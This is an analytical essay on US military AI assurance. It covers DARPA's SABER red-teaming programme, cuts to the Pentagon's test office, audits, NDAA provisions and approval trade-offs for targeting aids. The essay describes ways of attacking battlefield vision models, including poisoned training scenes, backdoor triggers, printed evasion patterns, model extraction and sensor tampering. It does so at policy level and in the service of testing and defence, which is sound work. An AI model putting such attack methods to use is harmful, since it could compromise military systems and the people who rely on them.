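Operational testers check whether a weapon will be useful in combat, which takes more than meeting a specification, according to *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, a fact sheet from the watchdog group POGO. A laboratory researcher can keep adjusting a pattern shown to a model until it works, but an attacker in the field has to put the pattern in place before the vehicle arrives, and it has to work in that day's weather. Data from a second sensor may conflict with the camera's, or the crew may notice a problem and take over. RAND's desert trial included real distances and daylight, but no crew and no second kind of sensor.

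Some of these complications help the attacker, because a real vehicle has data links and storage that can be hacked. Nathaniel Bastian, the Army officer who managed DARPA's SABER programme at its launch, complains in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that earlier work focused too much on the model.

American, Canadian and British operators took part in the third DASH wargame, described in DVIDS's *Human-Machine Teaming in Battle Management*. People typically took about 19 minutes to devise a course of action, and the software took less than one. The test was realistic only in using real crews, and its figures, like the earlier DASH ones, do not cover deception.

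### SABER's two vehicles

*Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025), a briefing for bidders, describes the gaps in the Pentagon's AI security testing that the SABER programme is meant to fill. The Pentagon tests the cybersecurity of new systems in six phases, ending with a mock attack, but it had no equivalent for AI. It also had no range where a red team could combine hacking, jamming and physical deception, and no guidelines for certifying such a team.

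The briefing identifies eight points at which a red team could attack an AI system. The team could arrange the scenes that training data comes from, interfere with a sensor, corrupt the sensor's feed, alter stored data, change the model, degrade the feed to the finished model, query the model for information, or show it a backdoor trigger or printed pattern. Jamming that only cuts a radio link does not count, because an attack must affect the AI. But the red team may use jamming as a first step towards deceiving the model.

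SABER has two series of exercises, each with a vehicle that already exists.

| | Ground vehicle | Drone |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Camera, thermal, GPS, lidar, radar, vegetation sensing | Camera, possibly thermal |
| Light | Daylight and the vehicle's own | Daylight only |
| Movement | Predictable paths | Free in three dimensions |
| Red team's aim | Lower the average speed | Make reconnaissance or strike missions fail |

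A questioner in DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) assumed that the ground vehicle came from RACER, an off-road driving programme that DARPA had tested at Fort Irwin, California, and DARPA did not correct the assumption in its answer. Both vehicles run small models that interpret sensor data. Language models are out of scope, so the exercises will not test GenAI.mil.

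The red team will work with four levels of information: white-box, gray-box, black-box and "hidden-box", which seems to mean that the team cannot even query the model. Comparing these levels may be the most useful part of the design. If the same team attacks the same vehicle with and without the model's weights, the difference will show how much stealing a model helps an attacker in the field. RAND could measure that benefit only on tiny photographs.

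### How DARPA will score the red team

The programme lasts 24 months. After four months of planning, each vehicle gets nine months, with experiments at the end of the first, third, sixth and ninth. Each event lasts at least seven days. The last two months are for writing up. DARPA scores the red team's effectiveness, R, as

R = 1/(θ_P · P + θ_T · T + θ_C · C)

P is the vehicle's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. T and C are the time and cost of producing the attack, put on a common scale. The three weights θ add up to one. DARPA wants R to be 40 percent higher by the fourth experiment than in the first.

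If the weights are equal and an attack slows the ground vehicle from 20 to 10 kilometres an hour, P is 0.5. If T and C are both 0.8, R is 1/0.7, or about 1.43. If the team later prepares the same attack faster and more cheaply, so that T and C fall to 0.5, R rises to 2. The team has reached its 40 percent goal, but the attack slows the vehicle no more than before. R is a reasonable way to judge a red team, because speed and cost matter to an attacker in war. But it is a poor measure of the vehicle's weakness, so readers of any future results should ask for P separately.

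The briefing confusingly calls 1/R a proxy for security risk, although 1/R falls as the attacks get better. It also lists the drone's failure rate as the red team's measure, but calculating P from that rate would give a stronger attack a lower score. The formula works if P is calculated from the drone's success rate under attack instead.

SABER's hypothesis is that a red team does better with the new tools than without them. In the schedule, the baseline is the same team's first attempt, when DARPA expects little or nothing from the contractors. Some of the later improvement may therefore come from the team getting to know the vehicle.

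The red team may be stronger than a real enemy in some ways, because it receives general information about the vehicle in advance and nobody is shooting at it. It may be weaker in others, because DARPA describes the budget as limited and excludes techniques classified above Secret, which probably include some methods that a leading state would use. The team also has months to prepare, while a state may have years. The vehicle could therefore still be unsafe if an attack in SABER fails, and an enemy might not be able to repeat a white-box attack that succeeds.

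DARPA does not appear to have published any results by early December 2026. It planned to start the programme in November 2025, and if it did, the ground exercises would just be ending. However, Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported a $3.9 million contract in February, and the software company Kitware (2026) announced a $4 million one in May, for work that includes field tests. If the schedule began with either contract, the ground exercises will run into the spring or summer of 2027. Even then the public may learn little, since the programme is classified Secret and DARPA has to approve every publication. The programme also doesn't include improving the vehicles' defences, although their developers will be told what the red team found.

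### Drone boats that failed without an attacker

In July 2025, a drone boat stalled during a US Navy test off California. While officials were trying to fix a software fault, a second drone boat hit its starboard side, vaulted over its deck and landed in the water, Reuters reported the following month. The boats came from rival makers Saronic and BlackSea. Video shows the second boat approaching at high speed and hitting a wave just before the collision, according to The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025). Weeks earlier, an accident in another Navy test had thrown the captain of a support boat into the water.

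These were reliability failures, and nobody has suggested that an attacker was involved. TechCentral.ie's *Software glitches plague US Navy drone programme* (2025) attributes the setbacks to software faults, failed communication and human error, and reports that the Pentagon remained committed to the programme.

Ordinary failures make attacks harder to measure. Suppose a drone completes 16 of 20 missions when left alone and 12 of 20 under attack. Even if the attack had no effect, chance would produce a drop at least that large about 15 percent of the time. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real fall from 80 to 60 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, testers would need about 80 flights of each kind. Fitting those 160 flights into a seven-day event would take about 23 a day, and the results would cover only one week's weather.

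### A smaller test office

The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) is the Pentagon's independent judge of whether new weapons work. DARPA planned to hand SABER's methods to DOT&E and other bodies. DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Resources* lists what the Pentagon lacks for realistic tests. It needs people who can collect and analyse enough data to quantify the risk of AI-enabled systems, and cyber teams that know more about AI in attack and defence. It also needs more dummy enemy vehicles with realistic coatings, camouflage and decoys. Without these, a vehicle detector could pass its tests and then miss camouflaged vehicles in war.

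In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the office. In *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted the authorised civilian posts.

| | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole office | 89 | 30 | 45 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Land warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |

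(Press reports give 126 posts before the cuts, but agree on 30 afterwards.) The cyber staff is almost back to its former size, while the land group, which would presumably oversee ground robots, has only about a quarter of its former posts.

Hegseth wrote in his memo that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed weapons delivery, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). The memo projected savings of $300 million a year. In November 2025 he said the Pentagon meant to accept more risk in buying weapons to reduce risk in operations, as Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports. This argument has some merit, because soldiers also die when equipment arrives late.

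The office's two previous directors argued in *The Pentagon’s Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma* that adopting new technology while cutting oversight could leave troops with tools that fail in battle (Schmidt and Guertin, 2025). In reply to the cuts, they proposed combining new testing technology with experienced staff rather than restoring the old office unchanged. Former officials quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* accepted that the cuts might speed up delivery, but feared losing an independent check.

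GAO's findings support the critics on capacity. The number of programmes the office oversaw fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in 2025, partly because some had finished testing or been cancelled, but the number per civilian post rose from about 3.0 to 3.8. Staff told GAO they had to take on subjects they did not know, and a stopped support contract disrupted access to test data for about two months. Military Times reports that the office was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on a fast-track purchasing route in February 2026.

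GAO found a higher risk of undocumented faults but did not confirm that any had reached troops. The lack of confirmed cases is only mildly reassuring, because an office with fewer testers will find fewer faults. DOT&E also plans to rely more on contractors' own tests, according to its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026). Those tests can show a lot about reliability, but a contractor has little incentive to attack its own model as hard as an enemy would.

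The Pentagon has taken 25 years of the office's annual reports off public view, according to Lebanon24, an Arabic-language site that summarises a Responsible Statecraft article. Officials argued that opponents could use AI to piece together American weaknesses from unclassified details. Critics answered that some direct links to the reports still worked.

### What the auditors found

In October 2026 GAO published a survey of officials working on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including tools that identify targets. Six had identified risks in using their systems in operations, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the systems after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Four said their project's requirements did not align with the department's principles for responsible AI.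 The sample is small, the answers are self-reported, and some projects were at an early stage.

The division that promotes these principles had filled three of its 10 posts by February 2026. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) adds that 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's plan were unfinished in April, and that a coordinating council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. The Pentagon agreed to give the council a charter and to address the staffing, although officials had told GAO they were unlikely to fill the vacancies.

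GAO has also criticised the rules for testing weapons in general. MeriTalk's *GAO Flags Gaps in DOD Testing Policies* reports that policies for most weapons spending largely omit practices such as involving testers early and testing repeatedly during development. Repeated testing is even more important for a model that its developers keep retraining than for a missile. The Defense Department accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations in full and five in part. The Navy rejected the remaining one, on continuous user feedback, because it considered its existing policy sufficient.

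A 2020 report by the Pentagon's inspector general warned that inconsistent security controls could let attackers steal AI technology from the department and its contractors, according to FedScoop's *The DOD needs to define AI and protect its data better*. The missing measures were basic, such as strong passwords and monitoring for unusual network activity. The department's chief information officer replied that the report left out some recent improvements.

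A later audit examined Advana, a platform that collects data from across the department for analysis. The office running it had connected 78 of 387 source systems without a data-sharing agreement, and 26 of 29 users with special privileges had received them without accurate and complete request forms, according to MeriTalk's *DOD IG Flags Advana Interface Control Weaknesses, Raising Data Accuracy Issues*. The office also lacked an effective process for monitoring access and did not check that incoming data was accurate and complete. It disputed 10 of the 12 recommendations. Officials had not thought the federal security requirements applied to every source system, and they planned to use fewer data-sharing agreements in future.

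The auditors reported missing controls but did not report any poisoned data. Hegseth has since ordered the department to build a separate platform for warfighting and intelligence data as part of restructuring Advana. If that platform has the same gaps, an insider could alter data that targeting software relies on, and the department might have no record of who did it.

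## What evidence armed forces require before use

Some of what GAO's auditors found missing in their October review was never compulsory. Several projects did not follow the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, which Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, described to KJZZ as a memo and "not a department instruction". An act of Congress is law and binds the whole department. Directives and instructions are policy, which staff must follow unless a senior official grants an exception. Guides and most memoranda are advice.

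### One targeting aid, from purchase to retirement

Suppose the US Army buys a targeting aid, a model that outlines armoured vehicles in drone video. The model runs on the drone's computer. The Army uses it over open country in daylight, and an analyst checks every outline. The contract is worth $40 million, and 200 analysts use the aid.

The AI Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide, which the Department of Defense issued in July 2025 (DoD, 2025), gives the most detailed account of what the Army should ask for. Most of it is advice, but it cites the binding policies. The table combines the guide with one ban from the defence authorisation act, the annual law that sets US defence policy.

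| Stage | What the Army has to show | Who decides | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase | The aid contains no DeepSeek model | Army buyers | Law |
| Purchase | Suppliers meet the Army's own security standards | Army buyers | Policy |
| Purchase | Where the training data came from | Army buyers | Advice |
| Training | The training computers have their own security approval | Authorising official | Policy |
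| Testing | The model performs within accepted limits | Test team | Policy |
| Approval | The remaining security risks are acceptable | Authorising official | Policy |
| Use | Someone monitors the aid and reviews its security every year | Authorising official | Policy, with exceptions |
| Retraining | The new model adds no unacceptable risk | Authorising official | Policy |
| Retirement | The weights, data and test results are gone | Army office that owns the aid | Policy |

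Published descriptions of the ban differ on which AI systems it covers. Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, writes that it covers DeepSeek and companies linked to DeepSeek's funder, while the defence secretary need only consider limits on other Chinese AI. The Congressional Research Service, in *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), describes a ban that also covers systems from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. A contractor who wants to build on another Chinese company's image model needs to know which description is right.

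For the training stage, the guide lists well over a hundred security controls, such as integrity checks on the model file, code review and logs of who changed the data. The programme chooses those it considers appropriate and feasible, and must record where it departs from the standard set. If intelligence analysts judge that the aid gives US forces a technical advantage, the anti-tamper rules for captured equipment also apply.

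During testing, technicians scan the software around the model for known flaws. If they repair a serious one, they have to test the model again, because the repair may have changed how it runs. The results go into a file for the authorising official, a senior person who accepts the security risk on behalf of the organisation. The official approves the computer system that hosts the model rather than the model itself, and the evidence about the model forms part of that system's file.

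The official can refuse, approve, or approve with conditions and a dated plan for fixing the remaining problems. DoD acknowledges that there is no single answer to how much evidence is enough, and each organisation sets its own tolerance for risk. Two officials could therefore reach opposite decisions from the same evidence without breaking any rules.

Once the aid is in service, the Army can usually add a retrained model without a new approval, unless the official decides that the risk has changed. This saves time, but old test results are weaker evidence about the retrained model than people might assume from the product's unchanged name. When the Army retires the aid, it has to destroy the weights, data and test results, but it cannot destroy a copy in a drone that the enemy has captured.

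The guide does not apply to systems already in operation when it was published, but organisations should use it when they update those systems and in their yearly reviews.

### What a security approval leaves out

The guide lists most of the attacks covered so far, including model extraction, training a surrogate ("proxy") model, poisoning and evasion. For attacks on a system in use, its summary table gives one set of remedies: control over settings, proof of identity, encryption, contingency planning, scanning and monitoring. These are sensible precautions against someone who wants to query the model or steal its file, but, like an isolated network, they don't protect against a tank painted to fool the model.

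The division of labour widens this gap. Authorising officials are not responsible for how well the model performs, though performance figures should inform their decisions. The guide sets no performance standard and refers readers to the Pentagon's Responsible AI Toolkit, which is also advisory. Evasion is both a security problem and a performance problem, so security staff may leave it to the testers, while the testers measure detection only in ordinary conditions.

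DoD calls for tests in a realistic contested environment to confirm that supply chain threats are under control. For the Army's aid, the most useful such test would let a red team paint and cover the vehicles before the drone arrives. The guide also advises monitoring for behaviour that departs from what the model learned and for floods of junk data.

### What Congress ordered in the fiscal 2026 act

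The act became law on 18 December 2025. Section 1512, which AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) reproduces in full, gave the defence secretary 180 days, until 16 June 2026, to put in place a security policy for all of the department's AI. The policy must address model extraction, tampering, prompt injection, data leakage, jailbreaks (inputs that get round a model's safeguards), supply-chain attacks and "serialization" attacks, in which code hidden in a model file runs when someone loads it. It must also set standards for testing, auditing and monitoring, and provide for staff training in recognising weaknesses specific to AI.

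Section 1512's list of threats names neither evasion nor data poisoning. The list is not exhaustive, though, and the section's phrase "unauthorized manipulation" could cover evasion. The Congressional Research Service's summary places data poisoning in Section 1512, but the enacted text names it only in Section 1513.

Section 1512 also ordered a review of the department's current AI security, with a report due to the two armed services committees by 31 August 2026. The report must identify gaps, assess the use of unauthorised AI software and recommend changes.

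Neither document appears to be public. In July 2026 the online library of DoW CIO, the office of the Pentagon's chief information officer, listed the Tailoring Guide but no Section 1512 policy. The Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*, an opinion article from August, said the report was still to come, and no sign of it has emerged since. The Pentagon may still have met both deadlines, because the library keeps some memoranda behind a military identity-card login and the section requires delivery to the committees, not publication. But contractors need access to the policy to prepare for it.

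Section 1513 is potentially the stronger measure because it applies to the companies. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), the Pentagon has to write a framework of physical and cyber security standards for AI and then change its purchasing rules so that contractors must follow it. The framework covers theft, tampering, poisoned data, counterfeit parts and disloyal insiders. It protects model weights, source code, training data and methods, and it applies to any company that develops, deploys, stores or hosts AI under its own contract or agreement with the department. This excludes a firm that only rents computers to the targeting aid's main contractor, even if those computers hold the model's weights. Such a firm would have to comply only if the new rules required contractors to pass the standards on to it.

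The strictest tier, for the AI systems that hackers want most, must provide protection similar to that of national security systems. Congress told the Pentagon to prioritise "highly capable" AI, which describes the large language models better than the Army's detector, which has only a few million weights and does one task. The section also requires protection in proportion to the harm that theft or tampering would cause, and a small targeting model could rank high by that measure. How well such models are protected depends largely on which instruction the Pentagon emphasises.

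The framework has no deadline. Congress asked only for a progress update by 16 June 2026, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026). The Pentagon is supposed to build the framework onto existing schemes, including the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which checks whether contractors protect sensitive data. CMMC began with the fiscal 2020 act and became final in autumn 2025. At the same pace, the AI rules would bind contractors in about 2031. On 13 July 2026, four months before CMMC's second phase was to start, the Pentagon suspended that phase and began a review to reduce the burden on companies.

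### Assessing the models themselves

Section 1533 creates a team under the Pentagon's chief AI officer to write a standard assessment for the department's models, covering performance, testing, documentation, security and ethical principles. According to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), the Pentagon had to set up the team by 1 June 2026, the team must finish the assessment method by 1 June 2027, and the department must assess its major AI systems by 1 January 2028.

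A system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year. The Army's aid has 200 users, so the Pentagon would not have to assess it by that date, or possibly at all. GenAI.mil would qualify easily. Basumallik and colleagues object that some of the most powerful systems, with the most consequential uses, may have few users. The number of users is a poor measure of a targeting model's risk, which depends on how many strikes rely on the model.

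They also criticise the act for leaving terms such as "governance structures" undefined, and for its long schedule, since AI companies release new models many times a year. The first criticism is stronger. A good assessment method should outlast individual models, but a vague one lets the department decide afterwards what it has promised.

In December 2025, the law firm WilmerHale wrote in *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025) that the team might draw on an AI risk framework from the Biden administration. That framework listed prohibited and high-risk uses, though the act does not require the Pentagon to make such a list. The team is now unlikely to use the framework, because President Trump's memorandum of 5 June 2026 rescinded the earlier memorandum and its associated guidance (Edwards, *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive*, 2026).

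Section 6601 requires the National Security Agency's (NSA) AI Security Center to write guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft or sabotage by foreign states. The law does not require companies to follow the guidance, but parts of it could become binding if the Pentagon copied them into the Section 1513 framework and from there into contracts.

Section 1507 of the act requires the secretary to give Congress a certification before eliminating certain cyber red teams that support operational tests. Section 218 creates an alternative test pathway for new software programmes, to "enhance agility". The two provisions are compatible as long as the faster pathway leaves red teams enough time to attack the software.

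### When AI writes the software

The aid's model needs ordinary software to draw the outlines and send them to the analyst, and AI may write some of that code. An instruction called "Accelerated Mission Software", in force since 8 September 2026, treats AI-generated code as unverified input that needs the same review and security tests as code that people write (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*). A person must approve any AI-generated change to functions critical to security or safety. Developers must also record the models, versions and significant datasets they used, so that if someone later finds a backdoor in a coding model, the Army can find out which of its software that model wrote.

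The instruction turns part of the Tailoring Guide from advice into policy. MeriTalk reports that for proprietary software, the department may use only AI tools developed under the guide's security requirements and formally approved by officials. Suppliers must guarantee by contract that they will not use government data or prompts to train models outside the department. These requirements apply to the tools that help write the aid's software, but the guide remains mostly advice for the vehicle-finding model itself.

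One provision concerns the model itself and requires the responsible part of the department to determine the risks of using each AI capability, check before deployment that performance benchmarks are sufficient, and keep checking them in operation. According to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CIO Issues Accelerated Mission Software Policy*, the instruction also links operational tests to the automated systems that deliver software updates. This could catch a retrained model that performs worse than the old one, but the benefit depends on the benchmark. For example, an automatic test on stored daytime video would pass a model even if it failed every time on the enemy's new camouflage netting.

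### When the aid becomes part of a weapon

The current version of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, dates from January 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", as quoted in AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). A commander can judge the situation, decide to launch the weapon and let it choose targets within limits, so a person does not have to approve every shot.

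The directive's requirements for the Army's aid depend on the platform that carries it. The directive excludes unarmed platforms, so it may not apply at all to a model on a reconnaissance drone. The same model makes an armed drone a semi-autonomous weapon if an operator selects each target. If the drone can select and attack a target without further human action, it is autonomous, and senior officials must approve it before formal development and again before use. A model could therefore go from needing no weapons review to needing the strictest one without any change to its weights.

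The directive's testing standard comes closest in US policy to a clear requirement for security against deception. It requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to work in realistic conditions against adaptive opponents who take practicable countermeasures. For the vehicle detector, those countermeasures include paint and decoys. If the weapon's behaviour changes, for example through machine learning, it must go through testing again. Instruction 5000.89 sets general test policy that also applies to other systems, and DOT&E issued a separate manual on operational tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems in December 2024. None of these documents can fix in advance how many flights or which patterns are enough, because that depends on the weapon and the enemy.

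The deputy defense secretary can waive the senior reviews for an urgent military need. Section 1061 of the fiscal 2026 act requires the Pentagon to notify the defence committees in writing within 30 days of each waiver, giving the reasons for it and its expected duration. Basumallik and colleagues point out that the section does not require a further notice when a waiver lasts longer than expected, so a temporary exception could become permanent without the committees being told.

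Trump's June memorandum ordered an update of the directive by 3 September, but the Pentagon had apparently not published one by early December. The memorandum also requires AI for national security to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and to undergo security and reliability tests, according to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement*. Contracts must ensure that neither an enemy nor a company can disable, degrade or materially modify a system. This prevents a supplier from switching a system off, but it could also slow an urgent repair if the supplier needs government consent for every change.

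A House draft of the fiscal 2027 act would extend the policy to AI that supports, recommends or materially influences decisions about force, according to the summary in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*. This would remove much of the difference between how the policy treats armed drones and decision aids. Such systems would need rules on testing, human involvement and "rapid revalidation" after changes. (The draft uses the numbers 1512 and 1513 for different sections than the 2026 act does.) A Senate version went further and would put detailed minimum rules for autonomous weapons into law. Final texts often differ from such drafts.

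### Who would hear about a theft

If hackers stole the aid's weights from the contractor, the Army would want to know within days, before the enemy could design paint to fool it. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes a bill that Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand proposed in October 2026. It would require large AI contractors to report national security incidents, such as stolen weights, within 72 hours of discovery, and material vulnerabilities or worrying behaviour by a model within seven days. They would also have to disclose how they protect their weights and who has access to them, and certify at least every 90 days that this information was still correct.

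The bill applies only to companies with Pentagon AI contracts worth $100 million or more, so the aid's maker, with its $40 million contract, would be exempt. The threshold spares small firms some paperwork, but they also tend to have weaker defences, and their models may be used in weapons. The seven-day limit is also weak because it starts only when the company discovers that a problem is material, so a company that takes two months to reach that conclusion would not miss the deadline.

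The House draft would create an incident programme inside the department to report, track and repair AI failures and vulnerabilities. The two measures would complement each other, since a contractor would notice a break-in at its offices, and soldiers a model that keeps missing tanks. Both measures are still proposals.

### Britain, NATO and Japan

Britain's main policy is JSP 936, *Dependable AI in Defence*. The Ministry of Defence published its mandatory first part in November 2024. Projects must assess their ethical risks, and each major defence organisation must name a senior officer for responsible AI. Britain has made binding much of what Czyz described as a memo in the United States.

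British policy is no more exact than American policy about how much security is enough. *Measuring Security*, a training card for defence developers, says that security should be proportionate to the system's use, the consequences of failure and the likely opponent, and should reduce the risk to an acceptable level without preventing the system from doing its job. For the targeting aid, this gives the team factors to discuss but no threshold for deciding that the system is secure enough. The card is not presented as a standard and does not replace the JSP 936 assessment.

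Each NATO country approves its own weapons, but the alliance can help members trust one another's evidence. Its 2021 AI strategy set out principles that include reliability, traceability and the ability to switch a system off. In 2022 it created a Data and AI Review Board, whose first task was to develop a certification standard for responsible AI, planned for the end of 2023. The revised strategy of July 2024 called for a testing network across the alliance. Shared tests would help most when several armies use the same detector, but if the tests missed an attack, every ally relying on them would miss it too.

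Japan's defence ministry issued guidelines in June 2025 for research and development of equipment that uses AI. They classify projects as high or low risk according to how much the AI influences the equipment's destructive function. High-risk projects undergo a legal and policy review as well as a technical one. The Army's aid would probably attract scrutiny under this approach because it helps choose what to destroy, even though it has too few users to meet Section 1533's threshold of 500.

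The European Union's AI Act does not fill the gaps for European armies because it exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a ministry or a private company supplies them. If the contractor sold the same detector to a police force, the exemption would not cover that use.

### An assurance case for the aid

British defence contractors have long had to write safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that equipment is safe for a particular use. An assurance case applies the same method to other properties, such as security. As well as collecting test reports, the author has to state what each result is supposed to prove, what assumptions the proof depends on, and what could still be wrong. Here is a short case for the targeting aid, with invented results. Its overall claim is that the aid is secure enough for analysts to use in open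 country by daylight, until the enemy captures a working drone.

| Claim | Evidence | Assumption | Doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The aid finds at least 90% of armoured vehicles | It found 372 of 400 in test flights | The enemy's vehicles look like the test vehicles | All 400 came from 20 flights |
| Paint cannot cut this below 75% | A red team with a surrogate got it down to 81% in 30 days | The enemy does not have the weights | With the weights, the team got it down to 35% |
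| The drone carries the model that the Army tested | The two files have the same digital fingerprint | Nobody has tampered with the drone's start-up check | Small |
| The model has no backdoor | Two scans found nothing, and the data records are complete | The labelling firm kept honest records | Scans miss some backdoors |
| Analysts reject at least 90% of false outlines | They rejected 564 of 600 in a trial | War is no busier than the trial | They never see the vehicles that the aid misses |

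The first claim looks secure. The aid found 93 percent of the vehicles, and if the 400 results were independent, the Army could be 95 percent confident that the true rate is at least about 91 percent. But vehicles filmed on the same flight share the light, the dust and the terrain, so the results tend to rise and fall together. Statisticians allow for this by calculating an effective sample size:

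effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ)

Here n is the number of vehicles, m is the number per flight, and ρ measures how alike the results from one flight are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With 20 vehicles per flight and ρ = 0.1, the 400 vehicles provide only as much information as 138 independent ones. The lower limit then falls to about 89 percent, which is too low to support the claim. Filming 400 vehicles over 40 flights, with 10 per flight, would bring the limit back to just over 90 percent, which is enough to support it.

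The second row shows why the overall claim needs an end date. The evidence that paint has little effect holds only while the enemy lacks the model's weights, which it may get from the first intact wreck. The authorising official could make approval lapse when that happens, or require the Army to keep a substantially different model ready. A list of test scores would not have shown the need for either condition. By contrast, the fingerprint in the third row, a short code calculated from the whole file, is nearly conclusive evidence. It also guards against testing the full-precision model but flying the rounded one.

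A serious weakness of the method is that the author usually wants the answer to be yes. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people aboard. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the case had failed to identify the danger, partly because people assumed that an aircraft with decades of service was safe anyway. The obvious remedy is to pay a separate team to attack the case, as a red team attacks the model, and to let that team write the last column.

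### Whether slow approval is itself a danger

In his AI strategy of January 2026, Hegseth says "speed wins" and accepts that moving too slowly is a greater risk than imperfectly aligned AI. The strategy also created a Barrier Removal Board to deal with whatever slows adoption. Basumallik and colleagues expect this emphasis on speed to shape how the Pentagon carries out Section 1513, which requires it to weigh the drawbacks of slowing AI down against the security benefits. They want Congress to check that the Pentagon does this rigorously. Kraus expects less conflict over security than over other kinds of safety, since Hegseth includes secure use in his definition of responsible AI.

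The case for fast approval is strongest for counter-drone systems, because troops without them are under threat every day. Hegseth signed a memorandum on approving these systems on 28 September 2026 and issued a corrected copy in November (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). Under the memorandum, commanders should weigh the risk of delay as well as the risk of using the system (ExecutiveGov, *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*). Lawyers should finish weapon reviews within 10 days of receiving the information they need. Officials are to issue interim approvals while the paperwork continues if tests indicate low or manageable risk.

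Both sides of this dispute can be right about different systems. Another month of testing is worthwhile if

p · H > D

where p is the chance that the month reveals a serious flaw in time to fix it, H is the harm the flaw would otherwise cause, and D is the harm from going without the system for that month. Suppose that a base without a counter-drone gun suffers two casualties a month, and that testers have a 5 percent chance of finding a flaw that would cost 20. Then p · H is 1, less than D, and the base should get the gun now. If an enemy could trigger the flaw in every gun on the same day and cause 200 casualties, p · H is 10, and the month of testing is well worth it. For the Army's targeting aid, D is probably smaller, because analysts can already search the video themselves, only more slowly.

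Nobody knows p or H without some testing. Advocates of speed tend to imagine ordinary faults, which appear in isolated cases and get fixed, but an attack can make every copy fail at once. Interim approval is a reasonable compromise if a few units receive the system first, since that limits H while still helping the soldiers in most danger. It is a poor compromise if the whole force receives the system and the remaining tests never happen.

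Slow approval can also be a security risk. If the enemy finds a paint that hides tanks from the model, the Army has to retrain the model and install the new version on its drones. If retraining takes two weeks and approval takes three months, the paint works for three and a half months. DoD hopes to solve this with continuous authorisation, in which a system keeps its approval as long as active defence and monitoring meet set standards, but the department had not yet defined the criteria for AI. The DoW CIO has since announced a broader approach to cyber risk, based on automation, continuous monitoring and threat-informed tests. A rapid retest of the aid would have to include the new paint, the old paints and a sample of ordinary vehicles, because retraining might introduce another weakness.

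The counter-drone memorandum saves time by requiring officials to use existing test results when another service or agency has already cleared a component or use. It also bars repeated safety reviews unless a material change creates new risk. This works well for explosives, which behave much the same in Arizona and Poland, but less well for learned models, because snow or a different enemy's vehicles may be a material change even if the software stays the same.

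Adm. Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, told a conference that he could see AI choosing targets in future, but that people first had to be confident it would deliver violence only where they intended, AP reports. The counter-drone memorandum gives officials little encouragement to wait for that confidence. An official who is unsure will find it easiest to approve a request, because every refusal needs a signed explanation and goes to a task force, and a request left unanswered for 30 days goes to the secretary's front office.

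## What evidence aviation regulators require before flight

Civil aviation puts the burden of proof on the manufacturer. An airliner cannot carry passengers until a regulator has accepted evidence that its systems are safe enough, and an unanswered request never counts as approval. But these rules were written for software that people write line by line, and more to prevent accidents than attacks.

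### How ordinary aircraft software gets approved

Engineers first assess what would happen if a system failed. The worse the effect, the rarer the failure has to be and the more rigorously they have to develop the software. The table gives the usual figures for large airliners. The software levels come from DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, known in Europe as ED-12C.

| Worst effect of a failure | Allowed rate per flight hour | Software level | Failure-free testing needed to show that rate |
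|---|---|---|---|
| Minor: slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 | D | 3,000 hours |
| Major: much smaller safety margins | 1 in 100,000 | C | 300,000 hours (34 years) |
| Hazardous: a few serious or fatal injuries | 1 in 10 million | B | 30 million hours (3,400 years) |
| Catastrophic: many deaths, usually with the aircraft lost | 1 in a billion | A | 3 billion hours (340,000 years) |

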